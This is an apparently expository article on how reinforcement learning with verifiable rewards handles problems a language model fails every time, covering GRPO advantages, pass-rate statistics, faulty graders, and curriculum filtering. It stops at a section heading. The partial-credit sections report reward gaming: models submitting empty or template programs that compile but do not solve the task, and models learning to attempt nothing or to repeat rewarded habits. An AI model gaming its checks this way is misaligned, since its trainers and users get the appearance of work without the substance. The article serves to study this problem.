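# What reinforcement learning should do with problems a model cannot yet solve

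## What happens in training when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known final number or a programming task with tests. The model writes an attempt, the program grades it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, without needing worked solutions. The method has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming, but it depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally. Ordinary training sets contain many problems that a given model fails every time, and trainers disagree about what to do with them.

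### From a grade to an update

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, from the reasoning through the final answer. The usual grading scheme is a *binary reward*, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to anything else, including a wrong answer, an attempt that runs past the length limit, or "I don't know".

A grade by itself leaves open how strongly to react to it. A success means little on a problem that the model always solves and a lot on one that it nearly always fails, so the trainer needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) credits to the DeepSeekMath paper, does without the critic. It samples several rollouts for the same problem (the *group*) and compares each reward with the group's average.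 The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives in its usual form:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes every token (a word or a piece of one) more likely if its rollout has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. The size of the change grows with the size of the advantage, up to a cap that limits each update. Since all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, a sound first step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed.

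If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) ≈ 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) The update pushes the model towards the two correct rollouts and away from the six wrong ones.

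Now suppose that all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, which is 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes all eight advantages 0. The model becomes neither more nor less likely to produce any of these rollouts.

Penalizing wrong answers more heavily makes no difference when every rollout fails. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, the mean reward is also −1, so every rollout still has an advantage of zero. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and the advantage is still zero. A group of eight correct rollouts has no effect either, because every reward again equals the mean.

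Reinforcement learning does not discourage wrong answers in an *all-fail group*, one with no correct rollout. Eight confident wrong answers leave the model unchanged, and so do seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". In the mixed group above, however, an "I don't know" would have received −0.58, the same as a wrong answer.

Many trainers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still move the parameters a little when every advantage is zero. That penalty carries no information about how to solve the problem. The advantages are zero because the rollouts are compared only with one another. If a PPO critic had predicted a reward of 0.3, all eight failures would fall short of that prediction, and the update would make them less likely.

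### How often a hard problem produces any signal

The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one rollout from the current model on a given problem is correct. It depends on both the model and the problem, and it changes during training. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For independent rollouts this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@32 of about 28% and a pass@128 of about 72%.

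What matters for GRPO is whether a group contains both right and wrong rollouts. A group of size G is all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, which leaves

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as the probability of a mixed group, an expression that both Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, and Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use. For groups of 16 it works out as follows.

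| Pass rate | Probability of a mixed group (G = 16) | Groups per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | about 7 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 63 |

For small p, the probability of a signal is close to G × p, as Xia and colleagues note. Doubling the group size therefore roughly doubles that probability, but it also doubles the computation.

In real training runs, a model gets few attempts at each problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Each run went through its 512 tasks two and a half times, with eight attempts per task each time, or 20 attempts per task on average. At a pass rate of 0.001, the chance of even one success in 20 attempts is about 2%.

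When a rare success occurs, the formula gives it a lot of weight. One correct rollout in a group of 16 has an advantage of about +3.87, while each correct rollout gets only +1 if half the group is correct. A problem the model almost never solves therefore contributes nothing to training most of the time, but occasionally produces a strong update toward a correct solution.

### What a run of zeros shows

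Trainers never see the pass rate itself. They see a count of successes, and a count of zero is weak evidence when the sample is small. Suppose that the true pass rate is 17%. The chance of sixteen failures in a row is then 0.83^16, or about 5%. Zero out of 16 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any pass rate up to about 17%. For zero out of eight the limit is 31%, and for zero out of 256 it is about 1.2%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation once there are more than about 30 of them.)

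A problem with a 17% pass rate is excellent training material because 95% of its groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. A trainer who drops it after one group in which every attempt fails loses a useful problem.

A selection rule can set aside problems that the model is able to solve. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model five times on 1,023 maths problems, using groups of eight attempts per problem. An earlier team's selection rule would set aside 218 of the hardest problems because they earned no reward in at least one of the five runs. Chakma and colleagues then sampled 128 attempts at each problem from a single fixed version of the model, and it solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

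They also estimated how much two lists would overlap if someone measured the same model twice and each time listed the problems with a pass rate of at most 10%. With eight rollouts per problem, about 63% of the problems on either list would be on both. With 16 rollouts the overlap would rise to 73%, and reaching 90% would take about 242. These numbers are for one half-billion-parameter model and one problem set, and they depend on how many problems have pass rates near 10%. But the sampling error behind them affects any model, and groups of eight or 16 rollouts are common.

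The length limit can also produce false zeros, because a rollout that is cut off counts as a failure. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit can make easy problems look hard, and they allow rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens when identifying hard problems for their model. But when Chakma and colleagues raised their limit from 1,024 tokens to 5,120, the share of truncated rollouts fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, and the list of hard problems changed no more than it did between two measurements at the same limit.

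### Three reasons for failing every time

With enough rollouts, a trainer can be confident that a pass rate is very low, but can't tell from the count which of three quite different reasons explains it.

The problem may be *out of reach*, meaning that it has a correct answer that the current model almost never finds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped network, described as a list of connections, and asked for the path from the centre to one named tip. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path, even after ordinary training. They then made half of the training set smaller networks, with five branches of five nodes each. With the same algorithm and binary reward, the model learned to solve the large networks too, which shows that it had lacked a skill it could learn.

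Or the problem may be *unsolvable*, meaning that it has no correct answer for any model to find, sometimes because information is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, start with a problem about a ten-question contest that awards 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one. Olivia answers all ten questions and scores 29, so she got seven right. They then delete the point values but still ask how many she got right, which the text no longer determines. Seven is still possible, but she would have got three right if each right answer earned 12 points and each wrong one lost 1.

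In other cases the conditions contradict each other. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694, but the problem also requires it to leave the same remainder on division by 7 as 5 + 694 = 699. The remainders are 3 and 6, so no number meets all the conditions. A solver has to do most of the work of a hard problem before finding the contradiction, so unsolvable problems are easy to confuse with hard ones. Peng and colleagues treat solvability, which is a property of the problem, as separate from difficulty, which depends on the solver.

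The remaining possibility is a *broken answer key or test*. The problem is fine, and the model may even be solving it, but the grader marks correct work as wrong. Zhang and colleagues found an example in moto, a software library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the bug report, removing a nonexistent permission should raise a certain error, as it does on the real service. The hidden test also required an exact error message that was not in the report. The model failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added a sentence stating the required message, it succeeded in seven out of eight.

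That case was typical of the data. In a sample of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks drawn from real bug reports, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two AI systems made these judgements, and a suspected fault counted only if the test failed a reasonable alternative fix when run. Two of the researchers checked a small sample without knowing the verdicts. They agreed with all eight verdicts on never-solved tasks and 25 of 37 on the others, so the true gap may be wider than these figures.

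Tests from real software projects are probably more prone to this fault than maths answers, since they were written to check one particular fix, but maths sets have it too. *RREDCoT* (2026) inspected a maths collection by hand and found wrong reference answers for almost all the simple-looking questions that were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution.

Under a binary reward all three causes produce the same row of zeros.

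### How common the problem is

Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-Math-17K, a training set of about 17,000 maths problems. With 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model produced a correct rollout on fewer than half of the problems. Some of the rest must have pass rates of a few per cent, because zero successes in 32 attempts is compatible with a pass rate of up to about 9%. Still, on most of those problems, a typical group of eight or 16 attempts would contain no success.

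The share of problems a model never solves depends heavily on how well the problems suit the model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that all eight attempts failed on 823 of 5,584 problems, or about 15%, from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Zhang and colleagues removed the programming tasks their model always solved, and it never solved 54% of the rest. These models are all small by current standards, and a stronger one would solve many of the same problems. Its trainers would then move on to harder sets and meet the same difficulty.

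### Five answers

Some remedies concern what a model should write when it is likely to be wrong, and describing them takes two more terms. *Abstention* is declining to answer, usually by writing "I don't know". *Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers at 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct. A model that solves one problem in a hundred and states 1% confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated but still bad at the task.

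Trainers have five main options when a model keeps failing a problem. They can give every failed rollout zero and keep the problem in the training set, as *ReDiPPO* (2026) did when it discarded only the problems its model solved eight times out of eight. They can use *curriculum filtering*, which leaves the problem out until the model's pass rate on it is high enough to learn from. They can supply help, such as a hint or the opening lines of a solution, so that some rollouts succeed. They can give credit for "I don't know" through a *three-way reward*, which sets separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence with each answer and reward it for how accurate that confidence is.

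## Give zero reward and keep the problem

The simplest policy is to keep a failed problem in the training set, give every failed rollout zero reward, and try the problem again on the next pass. This rewards only correct answers, which is exactly what the trainer wants. If the model were also rewarded for tidy work or for admitting that it failed, it might learn to produce those instead. With zero reward for every failure, a rollout that gives up never scores higher than one that tries. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail leaves the model unchanged, so a problem it cannot solve does no direct harm.

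A problem the model cannot solve now may become solvable later, because training on other problems changes the model. The problem's pass rate can climb from one in a million to one in a hundred before the model has solved it even once. When a success appears, its large advantage makes that solution more likely next time. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with ordinary GRPO and 16 rollouts per problem. The share of groups in which every rollout failed fell from nearly 45% early in training to about 35% at the end. So the model began to solve some of these problems without special treatment, but most of the all-fail groups remained.

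### What zero does under different algorithms

Under GRPO, the choice between 0 and −1 for a wrong answer makes no difference in mixed groups either. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. If two of eight rollouts are correct, rewards of 1 and −1 have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.5/0.866 ≈ +1.73, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. If the trainer subtracts the mean but skips the division, using −1 doubles every advantage, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. All of this holds only when there are two reward values. With a third, such as a separate reward for "I don't know", the choice can matter, because normalisation preserves the relative spacing of the three values.

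PPO's critic, by contrast, allows training to make the rollouts in an all-fail group less likely, but this effect fades as the critic comes to predict failure. The choice between 0 and −1 as the reward for failure matters only until the critic has learned to predict that number. A critic also makes predictions partway through a rollout, so in principle PPO can penalize the step where a promising attempt went wrong. But Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, that it is hard to predict from half a program whether the whole will pass, so PPO may penalize the wrong step.

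The simplest algorithm of this family, REINFORCE, can run without a baseline and multiply each rollout's update by its raw reward. A rollout with zero reward then produces no update.

| Algorithm | All-fail group, wrong answer = 0 | All-fail group, wrong answer = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No update | No update |
| PPO | Rollouts become less likely if the critic expected better | The same, once the critic has learned the new scale |
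| REINFORCE without a baseline | No update | Every rollout becomes less likely |

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They trained one version only on the wrong rollouts, each with a reward of −1, and another only on the correct ones. The table gives results on MATH's test problems, in per cent.

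| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

The model improved by 12.5 points without receiving a reward for a correct answer. This is possible because probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of wrong answers must raise the probability of other responses. Zhu and colleagues wrote down two objectives, one to raise the total probability of correct responses and one to lower the total probability of wrong ones. These differ only by a constant, so they would push the model in the same direction if computed exactly.

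For example, suppose a model picks the correct answer 2% of the time. Each update against a wrong answer raises the correct answer's score, the number from which the model computes that answer's probability, by 0.02 of a step. In fifty attempts with 49 failures, the failures would therefore raise the score by 0.98 of a step. Rewarding the one success would raise it by the same amount in a single update.

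The differences in the table must then come from estimating the average from a handful of samples, and from the details of the optimiser. Rewarding successes shifts probability towards the correct solutions the model sampled and takes it away from those it did not. Penalising failures avoids this, which would explain why pass@256 held up.

On problems that are truly out of reach, where the correct answer has almost no probability, the same arithmetic makes the penalties nearly cancel on average, because each wrong answer becomes less likely when the model samples it and more likely when the model samples the others. The model gets many updates, but they have no consistent direction. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as refining a model's existing knowledge, and their results can't show much more than that, since the untrained model could already solve 97% of the test problems within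 256 attempts.

*NGRPO* (2025) brings a uniform penalty into group-relative training. It adds an imaginary perfect rollout to each group when computing the mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight wrong answers, each answer then gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of 0.

Something close to a uniform penalty made little difference in one experiment, roughly as the cancelling argument predicts. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with −1 for every rollout in an all-fail group and +1 for every rollout in an all-correct group. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 46.88%, against 46.79% for plain GRPO, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was slightly lower.

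### Where the lost probability goes

When an update lowers one option, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a model gives 60% to wrong answer A, 38% to wrong answer B and 2% to the correct answer C. One large update against A changes these to about 41%, 57% and 2.1%, so nearly all the probability A lost went to B. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a few options hold most of the probability, any probability one of them loses goes mainly to the others in that group, whether or not they are right.

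When a penalty falls on an option that is already unlikely, the most likely option gains the most probability, and the model's choices narrow. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, calls this the squeezing effect and argues that it takes probability away from valid but less likely lines of reasoning. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which concerns training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, penalties become harmful only once the rejected response is already very improbable. Further penalties then achieve little and can lower the probability of good responses too.

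The text a model produces can deteriorate. When *DISPO* (2026) removed a limit on penalties for tokens that had already become less likely, accuracy dropped quickly and response length fell towards zero.

Some evidence points the other way. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it usually falls during this kind of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its starting level.

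These findings are compatible. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, and lowering the probability of a likely token evens out the distribution. The distribution narrows when penalties keep falling on tokens that are already rare. On a problem the model sometimes solves, penalties become less frequent as it improves, but on a problem it never solves, they continue for as long as the problem stays in the training set. So a flat −1 is probably both most dangerous and least informative on problems that are out of the model's reach.

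### Grading wrong answers against each other

An all-fail group can give an update some direction if its wrong answers earn different rewards, and those rewards could depend on how confident the model was in each answer. Ordinary GRPO gives every wrong rollout in a group the same advantage, regardless of confidence. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and found that a substantial fraction of its wrong answers became much more probable than in the starting model.

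Feng and colleagues penalise confident mistakes more. Their method, LENS, takes the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of each rollout (a geometric mean, so that long rollouts are not at a disadvantage) and converts it into a penalty:

penalty = c / (D − c)

Here c is the rollout's average token probability, and in an all-fail group D is twice the highest c in the group. If the most confident rollout has c = 0.9, then D = 1.8 and its penalty is 1. A rollout with c = 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.5. LENS divides these penalties by the group size, subtracts the group's mean, and multiplies the result by 0.25. With 16 rollouts, no advantage in an all-fail group can exceed 1/64, which is far smaller than the +3.87 for a lone success.

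Because LENS subtracts the mean, the update makes the less confident wrong answers more likely, since they score above average. LENS assumes that moving the model away from its most confident mistake is worth making some of its other mistakes more likely.

LENS did modestly better than GRPO on MATH. Averaged over two training runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a pass@1 of 56.6% with LENS and 54.1% with GRPO, and a pass@16 of 75.3% and 72.7%. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Base gained 1.5 points in pass@1 and 1.8 in pass@16. LENS also changes the rewards in mixed groups, but Feng and colleagues report strong improvements from changing the all-fail groups alone.

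Le and colleagues grade individual tokens instead. Their method, RL-ZVP, lowers the probability of tokens in failed rollouts, but by less where the model's entropy was high. High-entropy tokens tend to occur where the reasoning could go several ways, and the smaller penalty is meant to keep those alternatives available for later attempts. RL-ZVP also trains on all-correct groups, where it raises the probability of high-entropy tokens the most. Across six maths benchmarks, its average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 5.2 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base.

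It is harder to say how much of this comes from failures. Le and colleagues trained the smaller model without parts of the method and tested it on three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.79 |
| RL-ZVP, all-fail groups only | 47.25 |
| RL-ZVP, all-correct groups only | 47.75 |
| RL-ZVP, both | 49.90 |

Learning from all-fail groups added about half a point on its own and about two points when added to learning from all-correct groups. Most of the two-point gain came from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 questions. The method is also sensitive to update strength. At three times the best setting, average accuracy fell to 45.81%, below plain GRPO.

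### Credit for steps along the way

A failed attempt can contain a lot of correct work. If a program can check that work, the results are a better basis than confidence for giving different rewards to the rollouts in an all-fail group. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a score for verified steps to the outcome reward, with credit for good moves and penalties for bad ones. In an all-fail group, the signal comes entirely from differences in the step score, so there is none if all the rollouts have the same step score.

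Their clearest test used a chain of file operations with four stages. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed all four about 8% of the time. When only the outcome was rewarded, 65% of training iterations produced no update because every rollout had failed. Step rewards reduced that share to 8%.

They also tried theorem proving with Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof and lists the goals that remain. A four-billion-parameter model given credit for each reduction in the number of goals reached 90% success in 4.4 training iterations on average, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward alone. Both versions ended at 100%, except in one outcome-only run that broke down. The credit made learning faster and more reliable on theorems that the model could learn without it.

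Partial credit is less likely to help with problems a model cannot yet solve, because the intermediate steps may be out of reach too. For software repair, the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that a fix makes pass. Li and Shi found that two-thirds of 48 repair tasks had only one failing test, which leaves no room for partial credit. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without making any failing test pass.

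Training could still reward habits, such as running the tests after an edit. In another set of repair tasks, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on such rewards ended up running tests 7.6 times per attempt in one training run and 12.9 times in another. It also repeated failed commands less often. It still solved essentially none of the tasks. Li and Shi consider these habits a plausible first step towards success in a more capable model, but so far this model has mainly learned to do what was rewarded.

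When Li and Shi trained a model on theorems with only a penalty for faulty proof steps, its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid faulty steps is to attempt nothing. They call this the inaction trap and advise always pairing penalties with a reward for the outcome. But a model never earns the outcome reward on a problem it never solves, so penalties are the only training signal there unless the trainer also rewards good steps.

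Tan's thesis shows what can go wrong with partial credit. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. A program that passed earned 1.0, one that built (compiled without errors) but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The 0.1 was there to get learning started, and it did: the average reward of a seven-billion-parameter model on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But in the outputs that Tan inspected, the model had also drifted towards stock templates that built without solving the problem. (Many specifications were also so weak that trivial programs passed.)

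When every program in a group fails verification, a reward of 0.1 for building can affect training as much as a reward of 1.0 for passing, because GRPO's normalisation removes the scale. If one program in a group of eight builds and none passes, that program gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it were the only one to pass. The harder the problem, the more often building is the best result in the group.

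Partial credit also makes the average reward hard to interpret. After Tan removed tasks with poor specifications, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The thesis's abstract presents the second figure as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but because a program earns 0.1 just for building, a model would get the same average if 97% of its programs built and none passed. In a later experiment with separate counts for the two outcomes, a larger model could make up to four attempts per problem. The share of attempts that built rose from roughly 5% to 67%, while the share that passed verification rose from 1–2% to about 10%. In the training logs, when a first attempt failed, the model then submitted an empty or nearly empty program about half the time, which still earns 0.1 if it builds.

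### The price of waiting

Giving zero reward avoids these distortions but wastes computation. Le and colleagues found that generating rollouts takes about half the time of a training step. If every rollout fails in 40% of groups, which is in the middle of the range Feng and colleagues measured, about a fifth of training time goes into rollouts that don't change the model.

A single problem with pass rate p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve once, so a pass rate of one in 100,000 means an average of 100,000 attempts. At Qu and colleagues' limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt, one correct answer could take 3.2 billion tokens. Drawing new groups until enough of them contain both successes and failures doesn't help much either. In Li and Shi's file-operations test, a method that did this generated 5.6 times as many rollouts as it used, and 54% of its iterations still produced no update.

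Too many all-fail groups can also make the remaining updates worse. Le and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on DAPO-Math-17K with GRPO. At the start, the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch, and its accuracy on the test benchmarks fell sharply over the first 200 updates before recovering. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to a sparse, noisy signal, because each update depended on only a few mixed groups. Failed rollouts can also burden people when training happens outside a simulator. Li and Shi consider agents that learn by making real phone calls, where each failure takes up the time of the person who answers.

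## Remove the problem until the model is ready for it

One argument for curriculum filtering is that all-fail and all-correct groups use computation but teach the model nothing. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up about half of a randomly drawn batch. A trainer who could avoid them would get roughly twice as many useful groups from the same number of rollouts.

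### Why trainers aim for a pass rate of one half

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a binary reward has a mean of p. A correct rollout lies 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. It is half the probability that two rollouts on the same problem get different grades, so it can serve as a measure of how much grades differ within a group.

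The variance of the rewards is fairly directly linked to the size of training updates. If the trainer only subtracts the group's mean reward, the average absolute advantage is 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of the group that is correct. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the average to 2√(p(1 − p)). This curve also peaks at p = 0.5 but is flatter. At p = 0.1 it is still at 60% of its maximum, while the variance is at only 36%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient from one problem can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This bound rules out large updates from groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, but it doesn't guarantee large updates from balanced groups.

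Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a more theoretical argument. They suppose that the trainer penalizes drift from the starting model with weight β, work out the best possible model under that penalty, and treat its distance from the starting model as the amount there is to learn. They state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which again peaks at 0.5. But that is really an approximation for large β. Their exact expression for the distance is

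log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. A lighter penalty also moves the peak toward lower p. At β = 0.1, the distance is 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 6.7, about the maximum, for p = 0.1. So by this measure, a trainer who penalizes drift only lightly should prefer much harder problems.

A more basic gap is that the variance measures how strongly a problem moves the model in the current update, but not how valuable the move is. A problem with a pass rate of 1% has only 4% of the maximum variance, yet its first success may contain a method that the model almost never uses. How much this matters depends on the trainer's goal. Okonkwo and colleagues calculate that, to raise pass@k, the best pass rate to aim for is about 1/(2k), which is 50% for a single attempt but only about 6% for eight.

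The algorithm can also shift the difficulty at which the learning signal peaks. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model from the company Zyphra, trained by dividing each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A lone success in a group of 16 then gets an advantage of +15, compared with +3.87 under the usual formula, while a success in a half-correct group gets +1 either way. The average size of an advantage becomes 2(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so harder problems give a stronger signal as long as at least one rollout succeeds.

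The preference for middling difficulty is older than language models. Florensa and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots on automatically generated goals that the robots reached sometimes but not always. In the teacher–student curricula of the same period, a second program chose the learner's tasks, often by how fast the learner was improving at each one (its "learning progress"). *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) points out that exam designers have a similar rule, that a question is no use for distinguishing between candidates if they all pass it or all fail it.

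### Filtering once, before training

In the simplest version, the trainer runs the starting model several times on each problem and drops every problem whose pass rate falls outside a chosen band. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, runs each problem eight times and keeps those with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8, which means one to six successes.

A second, stronger model can help the filter tell hard problems from faulty ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) runs a weak model (7 billion parameters) and a strong one (30 billion) 16 times each on every problem. It drops problems that the weak model solves at least 15 times. It also drops those that the strong model never solves, because they may well have faulty answer keys. A problem that only the strong model can solve stays in the set, since the strong model's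 success shows that the problem has an answer the grader accepts.

The best edges for the band are less clear. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on three bands, using rewards based on written grading criteria. The scores below come from two parts of ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and from PLawBench, a legal benchmark.

| Pass rates kept | Examples | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | PLawBench |
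|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest band did worst on both parts of ArenaHard, but it also had fewer than half as many examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of quantity.

A filter applied once also goes out of date as the model improves. Bae and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter model, keeping only problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Filtering in advance with the starting model gave an average accuracy of 26.3% on five maths benchmarks, the same as no filter. Filtering in advance with a larger model gave 28.4%, and remeasuring pass rates during training gave 29.8%.

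### Filtering during training

The best-known method of this kind is *dynamic sampling*, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced as part of a larger training system. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and generate 16 rollouts for each.
2. Grade them, and discard every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. If fewer than 512 mixed groups remain, draw more problems and repeat.
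4. Update the model on the full batch of mixed groups.

Dynamic sampling discards only groups that would have had zero advantages, so it does not change the average direction of the update. It keeps the number of groups that contribute to each update from shrinking as the model learns to solve more of the training set, which would make the updates noisier. It is also the mildest filter, because a problem the model fails on one pass stays in the data set and can come up again on the next.

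Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Adding dynamic sampling after four other changes raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the five. They added the changes in only one order, so the gain from dynamic sampling might be different without the others.

Okonkwo and colleagues found smaller gains. On models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, dynamic sampling improved average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.7 and 1.6 points over plain GRPO. But it also generated 2.9 and 2.4 times as many rollouts for the same number of updates, and plain GRPO might have closed some of the gap with that many rollouts. Yu and colleagues argue that extra rollouts need not take much extra time. If every step has to wait for the slowest response, processors that would otherwise be idle can generate them.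 In their runs, the model reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. This argument is weaker for systems that generate rollouts continuously, because they have little idle time.

Bae and colleagues also discarded mixed groups in which too many rollouts succeeded or too many failed. They sampled 16 rollouts per problem and filled every batch with 16 groups whose success rates fell within the allowed range. Their results for the three-billion-parameter model are below.

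| Groups kept | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except all-fail groups | 24.9 |
| All except all-correct groups | 24.2 |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3 |
| Pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

The second and third rows are odd. Removing uninformative groups of one kind makes room for informative ones, so accuracy should rise or stay the same. Chance is a likely explanation, since a single AIME question is worth 0.7 points of the average. The three narrow bands all beat plain GRPO by more than three points, which is harder to put down to chance. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. (The gain of 12% that Bae and colleagues advertise is for one benchmark and starts from the model before reinforcement learning.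 Compared with plain GRPO on that benchmark, the gain is 4.8 points.)

Filtering also sped up learning per update. The model trained on the narrowest band, 0.4 to 0.6, passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. But so few groups fell in that band that filling the batches took many more rollouts, and training took longer overall.

To avoid this computation, a trainer can try to predict the pass rate before generating any rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) scores candidate problems with an estimator that learns during training, and generates rollouts only for those with a middling prediction. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small separate model for the same purpose and needs no rollouts beyond those it trains on.

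A problem's past results are the simplest predictor of whether the model is ready for it, but they go out of date quickly. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) picks problems by their past results and then checks the choice against the current model. Most of the problems that failed the check had become easy since the last attempt. Results can also go out of date for problems recorded as too hard, and that mistake may last longer, because if the trainer stops attempting a problem, there will be no new results to correct the record.

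### Bringing problems back

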